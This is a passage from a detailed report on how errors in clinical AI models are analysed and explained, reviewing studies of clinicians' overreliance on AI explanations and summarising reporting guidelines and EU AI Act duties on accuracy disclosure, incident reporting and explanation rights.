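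This is better evidence of a cause than a reviewer's note, because a mode that merely accompanied the errors should have little effect when added to other problems. But adding an area calculation also makes a problem longer, and the model might have done worse with any extra step. A useful control would be to add a step of similar length that the model usually handles well.

Yang also repeated the analysis on random subsets of 5 to 40 problems. The lists of modes overlapped fairly well: on average, shared modes made up 59% to 100% of all the modes found. Their order was less stable, with a Kendall's tau between rankings of only 0.33 to 0.44 even with 40 problems. A developer could use the list to decide what to investigate but could not rely much on which mode came first.

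Researchers can rarely run such tests on the same scale in medicine, because a computer can recalculate the answer to an altered mathematics problem but can't determine what the outcome would be if a patient's details were different. They could still test some of the ClinEdge types. If the X-ray alone determines the diagnosis, for example, they can replace a misleading history with an accurate one, or remove it, without changing the correct answer.

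### Whether reviewers agree

Expert reviewers often disagree about errors that call for judgement, which limits how reliable their reviews can be. In *MamaReason* (2026), two clinicians read the same 35 answers from a medical language model and marked those that showed "overthinking", defined as at least three repeated passes through the possible diagnoses without new information. Both marked 7 answers and left 15 unmarked, and they disagreed on the other 13, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians could see an automatic verdict on each case, which may have influenced them both.

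*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) asked 12 reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, whether errors planted in medical answers would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers judged each of 117 errors and agreed on 81 of them, or 69.2%. Reviewers said yes 80.3% of the time, and two people who said yes that often at random would agree on about 68% of the errors. Agreement rose to 84% after the researchers excluded four types of error, such as overconfidence, that affect care without clearly changing a decision.

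Explicit rules seem to help reviewers agree. In *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), two clinical reviewers used written rules to judge whether patient records supported, contradicted or left open 24 statements. They agreed on 22, with a kappa of 0.875. This small sample suggests that reviewers will agree more on whether a blood test was on file than on whether the model gave it enough weight, although the second question is closer to an explanation.

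Settling disagreements by discussion produces a single answer without showing how uncertain it is. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, two people labelled 1,700 items and disagreed on 165. One of the two, a senior neurologist, settled these disagreements and kept their own original label in 93 cases. The researchers later reviewed the model's apparent false positives but didn't change the labels or the main scores. Leaving them unchanged avoided the one-sided correction in the lung cancer study.

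### Knowing how the case ended

Reviewers who know the outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, as *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains. This hindsight bias affects almost any review of errors, because someone has to know the outcome to pick the cases. Breast screening offers the best evidence. When a cancer appears between a clear screening result and the next appointment, known as an interval cancer, radiologists routinely recheck the earlier mammogram for signs they missed. The review *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* cites a pilot study in which radiologists who knew the cases were interval cancers classed more of the earlier images as suspicious than radiologists who didn't know.

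Individual radiologists also change their minds. An abstract from the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018* compares nine readers' original decisions with their later opinions of the same mammograms. In 53 of 85 instances, a reader who had originally cleared the woman would now have called her back. The study included only cancers that were visible in hindsight, so a high figure was likely, but it shows that the same person can judge the same image differently at different times.

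Screening programmes have ways to limit hindsight bias. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, researchers mixed the missed cases with 90 normal mammograms, and three radiologists read them all independently before discussing the suspicious ones. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, five radiologists first read the images from 110 cases blind. In 53 cases, none of them saw anything suspicious, so they counted these as true negatives and did not review them again with hindsight. They discussed the other 57 while looking at the later scans.

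A hospital could review the invented ward's errors in the same way. It would mix the two o'clock records of the 22 missed patients with those of, say, 88 patients who had similar scores and recovered, then ask doctors which patients they would have watched more closely. If the doctors picked the missed patients no more often than the others, the records probably contained no warning that the model should have used. If they picked most of the missed patients, the hospital would have good reason to look for a fault in the model.

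This would require several doctors to review 110 records to study 22 errors, and experts' time is usually the main constraint. Automatic screening can reduce the work. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a program graded 1,664 answers and an oncologist reviewed only the 78 that it marked wrong. Fifteen of those were correct, 15 had trivial errors and 48 had clinically significant errors. The oncologist read fewer than 5% of the answers, but would have missed any serious errors in answers that the program marked correct. Reviewing a small random sample of those answers too would have given a rough estimate of how many such errors there were.

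## How clinicians use explanations when the prediction is wrong

The retail staff in the sales study saw explanations calculated from the true sales figures, but the doctor in the hypothetical ward example does not yet know the true outcome at two in the afternoon. An explanation protects her from errors only if it makes her less willing to follow wrong predictions than right ones. Researchers use the term "overreliance" for following a model's advice when it is wrong.

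Doctors' average accuracy doesn't show whether explanations reduce overreliance. Suppose a model's advice is right for 80 of 100 patients, and an explanation makes doctors 5 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong. They then follow right advice for four more patients and wrong advice for one more. Their accuracy rises by about 3 points, although the explanation hasn't helped them notice any of the model's errors.

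Some studies can't show how clinicians use explanations when the prediction is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested explanations only with correct advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with a model's predictions, and 88.5% accurate when they also had heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant, and these averages combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong.

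### Heat maps that gave the fault away

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians an unusually good chance to notice a model's errors. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause. Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

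One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

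Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The heat maps therefore recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, but the confidence interval for this benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect or recovered more than half of the loss.

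The experiment compares models rather than right and wrong predictions, and even a biased model is right about an 85-year-old who has pneumonia. Still, if clinicians did not clearly benefit from heat maps this revealing, they are unlikely to benefit from ordinary ones. In the study of X-rays from four hospitals described earlier, the share of heat on the chest differed little between wrong and correct flags. Clinicians may also need training to recognise a bright collarbone as a warning sign. Among the people who judged dog-breed models, only those who had both been told about shortcuts and seen TCAV results rejected the faulty model.

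### Written explanations and wrong advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested written explanations on 257 medical students in Wuhan, China. Each student answered 15 exam-style questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. For each one, they divided 100 points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and then divided the points again. The advice was right 73% of the time. Some students, chosen at random, also saw GPT-4o's reasons. The table shows the average percentage of points students gave the correct drug after seeing the advice.

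| Students | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.4 | 93.7 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| First choice was right | 96.2 | 96.8 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| First choice was wrong | 74.6 | 88.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. The advice was right more often than wrong, so accuracy rose by 3.3 points overall. If both effects stayed the same, explanations from any AI that was right more than 44% of the time would raise average accuracy, since 4.9/(4.9 + 6.3) is 0.44. Nobody knows whether the effects would hold with newer models, which make fewer mistakes but may also write more persuasively.

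The loss was largest among students whose first choice had been right. Wrong advice without an explanation reduced their points on the correct drug to 35.7, and adding an explanation reduced them by another 14.4.

Even someone who uses advice perfectly will lose accuracy when it is wrong. Khanna and colleagues model a student who starts with a probability *p* that the recommended drug is correct. After seeing the advice, the student's probability becomes

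$$\pi = \frac{p\,\mu\,e^{\lambda q}}{p\,\mu\,e^{\lambda q} + (1-p)(1-\mu)/4}$$

Here *μ* is the AI's accuracy (0.73), *q* is how good the explanation seems, and *λ* is how strongly the student responds to it. Without an explanation, the factor *e*<sup>*λq*</sup> is 1 and the formula is Bayes' rule, assuming a wrong recommendation is equally likely to be any of the four wrong drugs.

Suppose a student gives the correct drug 40 points and another drug 30, and the AI recommends the second. Under Bayes' rule, the recommended drug rises to 82 points and the correct one falls to 10. The student has reasoned correctly, because advice from an AI that is right 73% of the time deserves a lot of weight. If a fluent explanation doubles the weight of the advice, the recommended drug rises to 90 points and the correct one falls to about 6. The explanation therefore accounts for only the last 4 or 5 points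 that the correct drug loses.

The students also became more certain of wrong answers. Khanna and colleagues measured how concentrated each student's points were, with a score of 1 meaning that all the points were on one drug. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised the average score from 0.84 to 0.89. A more certain doctor may be less likely to ask a colleague or order another test.

Khanna and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that explanations of right and wrong advice seem equally good. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked three radiologists to rate how clinically correct a model's explanations of chest X-rays were. Explanations of wrong advice generally contained much less correct information than explanations of right advice, so a reader with enough knowledge could have used them to detect errors.

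The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. They saw the advice in four forms, for 20 X-rays each: alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, and with both. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy with only a written explanation was 6.2 points lower than with only a heat map and 7.3 points lower than with both. Having only a written explanation also led them to agree with the AI more often overall, in 67.3% of cases compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

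Text explanations did the most harm when the AI's advice was wrong but radiologists had rated the explanation as relatively correct. Participants were then about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. For example, an explanation might correctly describe a shadow in the left lung but wrongly attribute it to pneumonia. A doctor who checks the description against the X-ray will find the shadow, which may make the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

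A smaller trial, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), tested 111 junior medical students. According to the commentary *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions with no AI help, reliable help, or help that sounded authoritative but was flawed. Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, and correct ones produced no significant gain.

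Teng and colleagues conclude that the harm is stronger than the benefit, but a trial with 111 students in three groups could easily miss a moderate benefit, and Khanna and colleagues found one in a larger sample. Because the comparison group had no AI help, the trial also can't separate the effect of a misleading explanation from the effect of the wrong advice that came with it.

### Whether practising doctors resist wrong advice

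In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a scan and a short description, and asked them to type in their diagnoses. A control group had no AI help, and the other three groups saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in different formats.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
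|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with hardly any explanation, so the reasoning itself doesn't seem to have exposed errors. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that it helped radiologists recognise them, which may be true compared with the list of diagnoses.

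Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. A regression that adjusted for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct still favoured the step-by-step format. However, in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

The result for the list is more concerning, although it is based on few cases. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it gave the list, five when it gave a single diagnosis and four when it gave its reasoning. The errors were not all on the same cases, so some may have been harder to spot than others.

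Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the public with doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, ten of which the AI classified correctly. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The table shows how much the AI changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

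| Shown with the prediction and confidence | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the predicted diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Reasons written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This would happen if explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI without helping them recognise its errors. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the written explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can have it too. The language model rarely invented signs, and more often used ambiguous ones to support whatever the AI had predicted.

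In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph in a set covering 34 skin conditions. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. Wrong advice did not significantly affect their accuracy, whichever type of explanation came with it, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors were resilient to the AI's errors.

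The evidence that the doctors recognised the AI's errors is weak. Bad advice can't much lower the accuracy of doctors who are right about only one photograph in nine. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. The doctors also often did not rank the AI's correct advice first. The AI was right about 79% of the time, far more often than the doctors' first diagnoses were, although about 60% of their lists of three diagnoses included the right answer. They may have been cautious about all advice rather than good at recognising errors.

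The study's measure of deference doesn't settle this. It classes people as deferential if they got wrong every photograph that the AI got wrong. Each doctor saw about two or three such photographs. At 11.5% accuracy, roughly three quarters of doctors would get them all wrong without seeing the AI's advice, so the measure partly reflects how hard the photographs were. This may also explain why "deferential" participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice.

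In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with a prediction alone. Their gain was 8.1 points smaller with written explanations, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger, so the study doesn't show that explanations made them less accurate. Written explanations brought clinicians' confidence more in line with their accuracy, even when the AI was wrong, which could help them decide when to ask a specialist.

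### Why the results differ

Written explanations seem to affect accuracy more than heat maps do. Adding heat maps raised or lowered accuracy by less than 2.5 points, both among Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians and among members of the public judging moles. Written explanations raised or lowered it by about 5 to 6.5 points among Khanna and colleagues' students and the same members of the public. Xu and colleagues suggest that readers have to interpret a heat map, whereas a text gives them a complete story that links what they can see to a conclusion.

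The role of expertise is less clear. In the MIT article, Xu argues that clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while other people use it to form their opinion. The researchers also showed 320 medical students the same photographs as the doctors. The share who were deferential was 6.7 points higher among the students, though this comparison uses the same flawed measure. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had medical training too, and biased predictions still lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points.

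Khanna and colleagues found that students with above-average initial accuracy but below-average confidence lost the most when the AI explained wrong advice. They lost 12.4 points, compared with 3 to 4 points for less accurate students. Wrong advice can only lower accuracy where a student already had the right answer, so the larger loss doesn't necessarily mean that competent people are easier to persuade. The subgroups are also small, and a regression found no statistically significant difference in harm between more and less competent students.

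Knowledge of the specific task may matter more than general medical training. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists working in their own specialty rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses when they saw a single answer, whether or not it came with step-by-step reasoning. They probably noticed these errors by reading the scans.

The task also limits how much harm an experiment can detect. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study started at 73% accuracy, so their accuracy could fall much further than that of the doctors in the skin study. A fairer comparison would use cases that doctors usually get right without help and measure how often they switch to the AI's wrong answer.

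### Explaining only some of the advice

Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI is very confident. They calculated from their existing data, without testing the policy, that it would raise accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 3.3 for explaining all advice. However, the 4.4 points seem to be the average gain in only the 52% of cases where the AI was confident enough. If so, the gain averaged over all cases would be about 2.3 points, less than the gain from explaining everything.

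These figures imply that explanations also helped in the less confident cases, by about 2 points on average. Withholding explanations in those cases would prevent some harm from wrong advice but lose a larger benefit from right advice. The AI was right in 74.4% of the confident cases and 73.4% of all cases, so a policy based on its confidence would also do little to separate right advice from wrong.

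The same problem affects their proposal to show explanations only to less competent users. The calculated gain of 4.7 points applies to half of the students, so the average gain across all students would also be about 2.3 points. A hospital might still withhold explanations from particular users if a trial showed that explanations harmed them overall, but this experiment doesn't show that for competent users as a group.

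### Asking for the user's diagnosis first

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. They tested this by randomly assigning participants either to judge each photograph alone and then with AI, or to see the AI's advice from the start and then reconsider with it hidden. Final accuracy was almost the same in both groups, for the public and for doctors.

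Seeing the AI first increased the share of deferential participants in most comparisons. The largest rise was 19 percentage points, among doctors who saw written explanations. But the researchers report no significant effect for the public, and the measure has the problems described above. The recommendation is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that following it improves final decisions.

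Khanna and colleagues' results also show that making a judgement before seeing the advice isn't enough protection. All of their students recorded an answer first, but when the AI was wrong, those who had been right still did 14.4 points worse with explanations. Judging first may also have a drawback, since Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped when doctors saw them early but hardly helped once the doctors had formed a hypothesis.

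If a doctor records a first diagnosis and changes it after seeing the AI's advice, the system could flag the case for a second human opinion, as Xu and colleagues suggest. A hospital would have to test how often this caught errors and how much extra work it created. The MIT article describes a proposal for the AI to respond to the doctor's diagnosis by listing other conditions to consider. This might broaden the doctor's thinking, but in Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists followed wrong advice most often when GPT-4 gave them a list of possible diagnoses.

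### Showing uncertainty

Khanna and colleagues tested a simple possible remedy, showing users how unsure the AI is. They gave some students a single recommendation and others the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. The table shows the average percentage of points on the correct drug.

| Advice | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation |
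|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0 | 95.6 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7 | 91.7 | 18.2 | 11.6 |

When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered performance by 6.6 points if the advice came with probabilities and by 3.1 points if it didn't. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty makes this harm worse. They suggest that an explanation turns a cautious "70%" into a convincing story. This account fits a second measure: how often students changed their points as if the AI were more accurate than it was. When wrong advice came with probabilities, explanations raised this share from 63.5% to 76.2%, about the same as with a single recommendation.

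But students who saw both probabilities and explanations still gave the correct drug more points (11.6) than students who saw a single recommendation with an explanation (7.3), so explanations removed much, but not all, of the protection that probabilities gave. The difference between the two losses is 3.5 points with a standard error of about 3.2, which could easily be due to chance.

This format also named a second drug, which was presumably sometimes the correct one, so the second drug rather than the probabilities may have protected the students. To separate the two effects, researchers could show one group the AI's top two choices without probabilities. The probabilities also had a drawback, because students followed correct advice less fully when they saw them.

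Other evidence on showing uncertainty is discouraging. Everyone in the melanoma experiment saw the AI's confidence, and wrong predictions still lowered their accuracy by at least 14.6 points. The experiment had no comparison group that didn't see confidence figures, so the loss might have been larger without them. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024) added a step intended to align doctors' trust with an AI's accuracy, but the step didn't improve their diagnoses. The doctors still overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%, and the researchers note that nothing warned the doctors when they trusted it too much.

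In a study by Kayser and colleagues, participants given wrong advice were 7.3 points more accurate with a heat map and a written explanation than with the text alone. But when the advice was right and the explanation was poor, they were 5.7 points less accurate with both. Across all cases, the study's four conditions did not differ significantly. Participants ranked the model with text alone highest on average, so hospitals can't rely on users to choose the safest format.

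### Alarms that never sound

In most of these experiments, participants receive advice and then make a decision. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the biased models did harm mainly by lowering specificity, so clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have. On the invented ward, by contrast, the model missed the patient, and without an alarm the doctor had no particular reason to open the explanation.

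Even when a tool gives an alert, clinicians may judge an explanation by whether they think the alert is right. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses about a tool that predicts deterioration. They were not very concerned when two methods gave different explanations for an alert, provided the alert was accurate. The interviews used only accurate alerts, so they don't show how clinicians would respond to conflicting explanations of a false one.

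## What reporting guidelines and law require about errors

Clinicians often can't tell from an explanation that a prediction is wrong, so they depend on developers to find and publish a model's errors. Some rules require an explanation of a decision, whether or not the decision was right. Others require developers to disclose known weaknesses or investigate failures. An organization can meet either kind of rule without meeting the other. For example, a bank could explain every loan it refuses without checking whether its model refuses the right people.

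### The CLIX-M checklist

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 items that researchers should cover when a clinical model comes with explanations. Most are about the explanations themselves. For example, clinicians rate on four-point scales whether an explanation is relevant, coherent and useful for deciding what to do, and developers measure how much it changes when they retrain the model.

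Item 12, "model troubleshooting", is mainly about the model's errors. Researchers should sort the predictions into true and false positives and negatives, and give the frequency, mean and standard deviation of the features that contributed most in each group. They should also report how much the correct and incorrect predictions overlap, and whether they used this to improve the model. For images, they should at least compare the groups by eye. Several of the clinical studies described earlier made such comparisons.

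Keeping the four groups separate is important. Suppose respiratory rate is a main contributor on the invented ward, with these averages:

| Group | Patients | Average breaths a minute |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 18 | 30 |
| False positives | 27 | 29 |
| False negatives | 22 | 23 |
| True negatives | 933 | 17 |
| All correct predictions | 951 | 17.2 |
| All wrong predictions | 49 | 26.3 |

In the last two rows, fast breathing is associated with error largely because more than half of the wrong predictions are alarms, compared with 2% of the correct ones, and patients who set off an alarm breathe fast whether or not the alarm is right. Among these patients, the breathing rates for wrong and correct alarms differ by only one breath a minute. The gap between missed patients and true negatives is larger, at six breaths a minute, but it may only mean that the missed patients were at somewhat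 higher risk, as the model had estimated.

If missed patients and true negatives have nearly the same values, the model may lack information that would separate them, it may not use information it has, or the outcomes may simply be uncertain. A paper could satisfy Item 12 without testing any of these explanations.

Item 5 defines correctness as the share of evaluated explanations that match a known truth, but doesn't specify that the evaluated cases should include wrong predictions. Brankovic and Cook's own earlier study of ward alerts, which calculated such a share only for correctly predicted alerts, would apparently satisfy the item.

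The checklist grew out of a qualitative study at the Australian e-Health Research Centre on the ethical risks of clinical AI tools that provide explanations. Brankovic and colleagues combined the study's findings with recent papers they found through PubMed, and illustrated the items with hypothetical applications. They call the checklist provisional and plan to register it with the EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines for health research. They also plan to revise it through a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts works towards agreement over several rounds. They expect the final step to be trials at several institutions.

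### Guidelines for prediction models and trials

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the guidance for reporting clinical prediction models, including those that use machine learning. Zhang and colleagues, cited earlier on interpretable risk models, describe it as mainly concerned with whether the methods are complete. In their account, researchers should report how well the model ranks patients, along with its calibration, practical usefulness and fairness. These measures all summarize results over many patients, so a paper on the ward model could report every one of them without examining any of the model's 22 misses.

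Zhang and colleagues propose adding to this guidance that researchers check that explanations make clinical sense, repeat the SHAP calculation on, for example, 1,000 resampled datasets to see whether the ranking of features holds, and compare the important features with medical knowledge. These checks could expose an unstable or implausible explanation, but none of them compares explanations of correct predictions with explanations of incorrect ones.

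The guidance on errors is more direct for randomised trials. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* sets out the CONSORT-AI guideline. Under item 19, researchers should describe the results of any analysis of the system's errors and how they identified those errors. If they did no such analysis, they should explain why.

Many trials don't follow this. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* reviewed 19 trial reports and 21 protocols from 35 trials, and found that they consistently lacked information on how to identify and analyse errors. Even a trial that complies may not explain the model's errors. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the protocol for another review, counts exploratory error analysis, subgroup analysis or adversarial testing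 as an error analysis. A table of error rates by age group would therefore count, although it wouldn't show why the model did worse on one group.

### Disclosing known limits in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. The duties most relevant to errors apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and systems in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices.

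According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers of high-risk systems must supply instructions for use that state the expected level of accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. "When appropriate", the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people and specifications for its input data. The provider of the ward model might therefore have to publish its sensitivity of 45%, and warn hospitals if it knew that the model underestimated risk in patients without a lactate result.

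The usefulness of this duty depends on how well the provider searches for weaknesses. In the study of collapsed lungs described earlier, the model did much worse on patients without a chest drain. A provider would have had to disclose this once the radiologist had noticed it. Before then, a regulator would have had to argue that the problem was foreseeable. Slice discovery and error trees could help a provider find such groups, but Article 13 doesn't prescribe a method.

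Article 13 also requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities to provide information that helps explain its output. An ordinary SHAP display might help meet the transparency requirement, but it wouldn't show a hospital when the model is likely to be wrong.

### Investigating serious incidents

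Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an error explanation. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including a death, serious harm to someone's health and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

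According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report an incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. For widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

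A wrong prediction alone doesn't trigger these duties. If the ward model misses a patient and a nurse notices in time, there may be no serious incident to report. If the patient dies, someone has to judge whether the missing alarm contributed, which depends on what staff would have done if it had sounded. It is unclear from the definition whether a 12% score that was a fair estimate at the time counts as a malfunction, although "incident" may be broad enough to cover it.

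The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the ward model the morning after a death, for example, could destroy evidence. Many of the tests described earlier, such as rescoring the patient with a normal lactate result, would still be possible because they leave the model unchanged. Article 73 doesn't specify which tests to run or require the provider to share its findings with the patient or family.

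For AI systems that are medical devices or their safety components, Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights. A death after a missed alarm would normally fall under the EU's medical-device rules instead. A model that systematically missed patients of one ethnic group might fall under Article 73 if the failure broke EU discrimination law.

The European Commission had to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. It published a draft for comment that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system as one aim, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns. This could reveal recurring faults that no single hospital sees often enough to recognise, but only among errors that cause serious harm and that someone connects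 to the system.

### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on a system's output. The right covers most kinds of Annex III system. It applies if the decision has legal effects or affects a person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

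The person doesn't have to show that the decision was wrong, and the deployer doesn't have to find out whether it was. The loan applicant who was refused on an income of £30,000 could learn that the bank used a credit model and that her income was the main reason. This would help her if the bank had recorded her income incorrectly, but she wouldn't learn whether she would have repaid the loan or how often the model is wrong about people like her.

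The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively, and complains that people currently can't challenge those that are unfair, discriminatory or erroneous. To challenge a model's reliability and not just the facts in her file, the applicant would probably need some of the accuracy information that Article 13 requires providers to give the bank. Article 86 doesn't expressly entitle her to it.

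The ward patient would probably have no such right. A system that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device is not on the Annex III list. Even for a listed system, a hospital could argue that an alarm that never sounded led to no decision.

### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

Most of these duties have no practical effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

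| Duty | Does it depend on a failure? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13: disclose accuracy and known limits | No | Applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Article 73: report and investigate serious incidents | Yes, one that leads to serious harm | Formally applies, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not |
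| Article 86: explain individual decisions | No | Same as Article 73 |

Articles 73 and 86 are outside the postponed part of the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reporting. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the postponed part contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Providers and deployers therefore probably don't have to comply until those rules apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* supports this reading, since it lists the rules for high-risk systems under 2027 and 2028, not under the enforcement that began in August 2026.

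High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A private hospital, however, could keep using an unchanged ward model bought in 2027 without ever receiving the instructions that Article 13 requires. The Commission can also limit Article 13 for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection, so the duty may be narrower for medical devices. It must specify any such cases by 2 August 2027.

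### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers attach a card to each explanation, stating what the reader can and can't conclude from it. In one example, a bank tells a 32-year-old applicant that she would have got a loan with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She plans to save the extra $10,000 over two years. But by then she will be 34 and may have a higher income, and the explanation doesn't guarantee that the model would accept her with those changes.

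The card would state how far the advice holds. A counterfactual *x*<sub>*C*</sub> is stable if it lies inside a range of cases that all get the favourable result:

$$f(x) \ge t \quad \text{for all } l < x < u, \qquad \text{where } l < x_C < u$$

Here *f* is the model's score, *t* is the decision threshold, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits for each feature. The researchers made a card for a model trained on German credit data. According to the card, an applicant without savings should save 100 Deutschmarks, and any larger amount will also work as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. The card also lists a change of job or in the number of dependants as something that could alter the result.

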